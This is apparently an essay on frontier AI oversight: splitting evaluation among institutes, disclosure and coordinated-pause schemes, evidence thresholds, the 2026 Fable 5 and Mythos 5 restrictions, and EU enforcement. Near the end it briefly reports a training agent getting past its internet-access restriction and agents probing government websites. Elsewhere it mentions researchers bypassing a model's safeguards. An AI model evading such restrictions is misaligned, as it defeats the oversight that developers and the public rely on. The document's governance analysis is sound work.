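Splitting the work among six bodies doesn't reduce the average loss, but it makes a disaster that exposes everyone very unlikely. Giving every evaluator access to everything would provide the most second opinions, but it is the worst arrangement for security. Two evaluators for each developer is a reasonable compromise. A central body would compare better if it could afford much better protection than six small ones. All the figures would be lower if evaluators worked on the developers' own computers and took no models away.

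A government that wanted to suppress a finding would also have an easier time with one institute on its own territory than with several abroad. But placing institutes abroad offers less protection than it seems to, because most of the leading developers are American and Washington could pressure the companies that give the institutes access. *Safer together*, which draws on a report by The Future Society, warns that institutes shouldn't depend too heavily on one another for critical work, because a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation.

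*Safer together* compares three ways to run a secretariat for the international network. A rotating secretariat would share influence, but it might lose experience and change priorities with each new host. A permanent one in a single country would be more consistent, but other members might suspect the host of favouring itself. An organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations could offer legal immunity and collect contributions in proportion to members' economies, but it would make decisions more slowly and probably focus less on the most advanced models. Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the second option.

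The risk that everyone makes the same mistake is easier to overlook. *Safer together* suggests that institutes could recognise one another's evaluations, which would save developers time and money because a model tested in one country wouldn't need testing again in the other nine. But if Singapore had been the only institute to test Llama's mathematics in 2024, the others would have accepted a score about six points too low. Mutual recognition suits routine tests with a long record of agreement. For a dangerous capability near a threshold, a second institute should repeat at least part of the work, using its own software.

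The network could centralise its contact point, reporting formats and choice of reference models, and leave the testing to several organisations. The central office would then need little access to models, which would limit what a thief could steal from it. It could receive warnings, assign evaluators and pay them from the common fund. It would also publish disagreements between evaluators instead of averaging them into one verdict, because an evaluator who disagrees with the rest may be the only one whose test worked.

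## Who decides what to test next and what to restrict?

A central office that assigns evaluators also has to decide what they should test, and somebody has to decide whether their findings justify restricting a model. These decisions need different procedures. A badly chosen test wastes a few weeks of an evaluator's time, and the office can correct the mistake at its next meeting. A bad decision about restricting a model can take a product away from millions of people or leave a dangerous one in use.

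AI evaluators could choose tests at regular meetings, much as influenza experts meet twice a year, although they would have to meet more often. At each meeting they would retire tests that the best models have saturated and add tests for new threats. After July 2026, for example, they might have added one for agents that coordinate during an evaluation. They should also keep some time free for urgent reports. Developers could suggest tests, since they often see new problems first, but those with a vote could steer the network away from their own weak points.

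Restricting a model requires an authority that the developer must obey, a standard of evidence, and a way to appeal. Two earlier proposals describe how a finding moves from the first report to a response, but neither provides all three.

### From a report to someone who can act

The 2024 clearinghouse proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapts the way researchers privately report software flaws. "Finders", such as developers, evaluators and independent researchers, would send a coordinator evidence of dual-use capabilities, which could help either attackers or defenders. The coordinator, preferably inside the US government, would sort the reports and forward the important ones to "defenders", including government agencies, AI companies, and firms such as DNA manufacturers, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

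In one imagined case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure unaided. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the American cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer protects the model against theft. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The plan works only if defenders learn of the ability before attackers can use it.

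Under the proposal, developers would report abilities that pose a "serious risk" to security or public health, but it sets no threshold for "serious". Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal complained that existing definitions were too loose. Companies might then report everything to avoid penalties, or very little to protect their reputations. The proposal allows for 100 to 1,000 reports a year and a staff of 15, at a cost of about $8 million. At the upper end, each staff member would handle more than one report a week.

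People who find dangerous capabilities also face legal risks. A model might work out classified nuclear information, and the person who prompted it could then be liable for receiving secrets. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets, and in 2024 their employees had no specific protection if they reported a danger. The proposal therefore asks Congress to set up the coordinator, require developers to report dangers, and protect people who report them.

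Congress has not created such an office. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the proposal, has since called for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse would help with flaws that a model discovers, which is different from warning others that the model has become able to discover them.

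Even a fully staffed coordinator could not restrict anything. It would pass evidence to an agency or a developer, which would decide how to act, using whatever powers it already had.

### From one failed test to a general pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how several developers could respond when one of them finds a dangerous capability. Evaluators test frontier models, and when a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. Other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. The first developer then isolates its model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

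The pause would also cover research papers that could help others build a similar model, and access to similar models already on sale. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, participating developers would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett don't say what counts as failing a set of evaluations, except that the threshold should be very high because a pause is so disruptive. They also don't define a "similar" model. If similarity means using about as much computing power, a single failure could pause work at almost every frontier developer. If it means sharing a design, developers that keep their designs secret may not know whether the notice applies to them.

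They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who notifies other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The developer | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
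| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising for the near term and see a legal requirement as the eventual goal. In 2023 they could name only one organisation capable of filling that role, ARC Evals, now called METR. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no published right to warn one about the other's model or to tell either to stop.

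Competition law is the main legal obstacle to developers agreeing to hold back models. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and section 1 of America's Sherman Act both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and an agreement between rivals not to release products comes close to that. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Each company could instead make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and an auditor could pass notices between them. Contracts have another weakness, because a developer with a very profitable model might pay the penalty and carry on.

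A leading developer could also raise a false alarm to hold back its competitors, while one that had fallen behind might welcome any pause that let it catch up. Publishing how evaluators ran the tests would make it harder for either to win support for an unjustified pause.

Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to last long enough for Chinese companies to catch up. That was reasonable in 2023, but in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tests. A six-month pause that excluded their developers could let them close most of the gap.

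### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose 5% of new models have a certain dangerous ability. A test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it raises an alarm for 80% of the models that have the ability, and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it also raises one for 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are not. The test raises an alarm for 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the others, so after one alarm the probability that a model is dangerous is

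40 / (40 + 95) = 30%.

A second evaluator then tests the same 135 models. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, it raises an alarm for 32 of the 40 dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 others. After two alarms the probability is

32 / (32 + 9.5) = 77%.

If the second test raises no alarm, the probability falls to 9%, which is still higher than before anyone tested the model.

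The second alarm is much weaker evidence if both evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose they use the same grading software, and half of the first evaluator's false alarms recur in the second test. There would then be 47.5 false double alarms instead of 9.5, and the probability after two alarms would be only 40%.

To decide whether to restrict the model, an authority also needs to estimate the harm that a restriction would avert, *H*, and its cost, *C*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when

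*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose restricting a dangerous model would prevent $200 million of harm. Delaying an unreleased model costs $20 million, while withdrawing a model that people already rely on costs $100 million.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Expected harm averted | Delay an unreleased model? | Withdraw a model in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | $10 million | No | No |
| One alarm | 30% | $59 million | Yes | No |
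| One alarm, then a test without one | 9% | $17 million | No | No |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | $154 million | Yes | Yes |

One alarm is therefore enough to hold back a release, but in this example the authority would need a second test to withdraw a product permanently. The second evaluator has to get access, set up its own software and read the transcripts. Even AISI's lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks.

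Whether to suspend the product while waiting for a second test depends on how quickly the harm would arrive. Suppose the test takes two weeks and suspending the product for that time costs $10 million. If a dangerous model would do $20 million of damage in those two weeks, suspension averts an expected $6 million, which is less than it costs, so the authority should leave the product running until the second result. If the model would do $100 million of damage in that time, suspension averts an expected $30 million or so, and the authority should suspend the product at the first alarm. The case for acting on the first alarm is even stronger before the release of an open-weight model, because the model could not be retrieved by the time a second alarm came.

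The estimate of harm can matter more than the tests. A model that raises no alarm in its first test still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If an authority put the harm at $2 billion, the expected harm from such a model would be about $23 million, more than the $20 million cost of a delay, so the rule would hold back every new model regardless of its first test result. An official who wants to restrict a model can justify doing so by choosing a large enough estimate, so the authority should publish its estimate along with the test results. The estimate should also exclude any harm that attackers could do just as easily with another model, because withdrawing one product prevents very little harm if three rivals have the same ability.

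False alarms are especially disruptive under coordinated pausing. If six developers each test a harmless model with a 10% false alarm rate, there is a 47% chance that at least one model will fail and stop all six. Requiring a second independent test, with the same false alarm rate, to confirm any failure reduces that to about 6%. A sensible version would have the first alarm stop only the developer whose model failed, and extend the pause to the other developers after a second evaluator had confirmed the result and checked whether the others' models had the same ability.

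### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government restricted two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber-defenders. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order didn't mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its paper *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

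Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reports. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

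Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much narrower dispute. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one way around Fable 5's safeguards. It believed the order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find some software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

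If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 because of that report averted almost no harm, even though nobody disputed that Amazon's technique worked. But the comparison covers only part of the government's case. A foreign intelligence service might have found a more powerful way round the safeguards, or obtained Mythos 5 from an approved user. The way the government eased the restrictions suggests it cared who had access. On 26 June it let approved organisations use the less protected Mythos 5 again, after reviewing what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls "diversion risks". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted.

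The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders weigh these possibilities. Anthropic had worked with officials to test Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved it. If so, they changed their minds within days and didn't publicly explain what they had learned.

The restrictions deprived cyber-defenders of a tool they were using to repair software. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had by then found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that users in allied countries also lost access, and that some European politicians described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

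#### Was it legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules fit. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself, such as source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but doesn't see the model's parameters. The government could reply that a competitor can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. The essay finds this unpersuasive because engineers can also laboriously work out a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

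The order also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet it restricted nearly every foreigner. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress said the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls.

Kessler said such letters don't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic also had no clear place to appeal. Its staff negotiated with officials almost daily. A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June, but the restrictions ended a week later.

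#### How the models came back

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own account would be more convincing, especially since a favourable view of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the order.

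In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

The order covered only Anthropic, although the government later asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Under the June executive order, companies can volunteer models for government review up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the scheme less voluntary than it sounds. Companies also get little assurance in return, since Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 beforehand and this did not prevent the order against it.

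Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Under the first criterion, the comparison with weaker models would have come up before anyone restricted Fable 5. But companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale, so a public body should set the score at which it would act.

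The government could have acted quickly with a similar order that was easier to defend. It could have suspended Fable 5 for two weeks, given Anthropic the evidence in writing, and had CAISI run the same prompts on rival models. The suspension would have lapsed unless a second evaluator confirmed that the model added a serious danger. An independent panel with security clearances could have heard Anthropic's appeal without publishing anything useful to attackers.

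### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes both pauses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

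OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

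In each case the developer decided alone, using evidence from its own systems. This is quick because the people who see the problem can stop the run the same day, without proving anything to a court or negotiating with a rival. A single alarm can justify a pause in training because pausing is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that customers use.

The developer also decides when the danger has passed. "When we are confident" is a poor threshold for outsiders, who can't check whether the company found a solution or lost patience. OpenAI could have named the tests its new safeguards had to pass before it restarted, and asked an embedded evaluator to confirm the results.

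Both companies paused some work in August, each under its own plan and timeline, but neither pause bound any other developer. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI's September incident would also have led an auditor to ask whether Google's or Meta's agents could get past similar restrictions. If they could, OpenAI's pause protected the public only from OpenAI's agents.

### What the European Commission can order

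The European Union has written more of the procedure down in advance. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the law's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

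The panel itself can't restrict a model. The Commission decides whether to follow up, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

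This order fits the arithmetic of successive alarms. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a danger, so a single worrying result could justify an alert. The Commission's evaluation could then supply the second test. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The law doesn't repeat that standard for withdrawing a model, which it allows where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission should apply the stricter wording to both, since withdrawing a model usually costs more than reducing the risk.

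A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, a route of appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. But court cases can take years, and a withdrawn product may be obsolete by the time its developer wins. A review within the first few weeks would help the developer more than a later judgment.

An alert about one company's model doesn't automatically restrict its competitors' models. But the law applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers, so the Commission could look into rival models at the same time. It could then find out whether people would still be able to get the same capability elsewhere if the first model were withdrawn.
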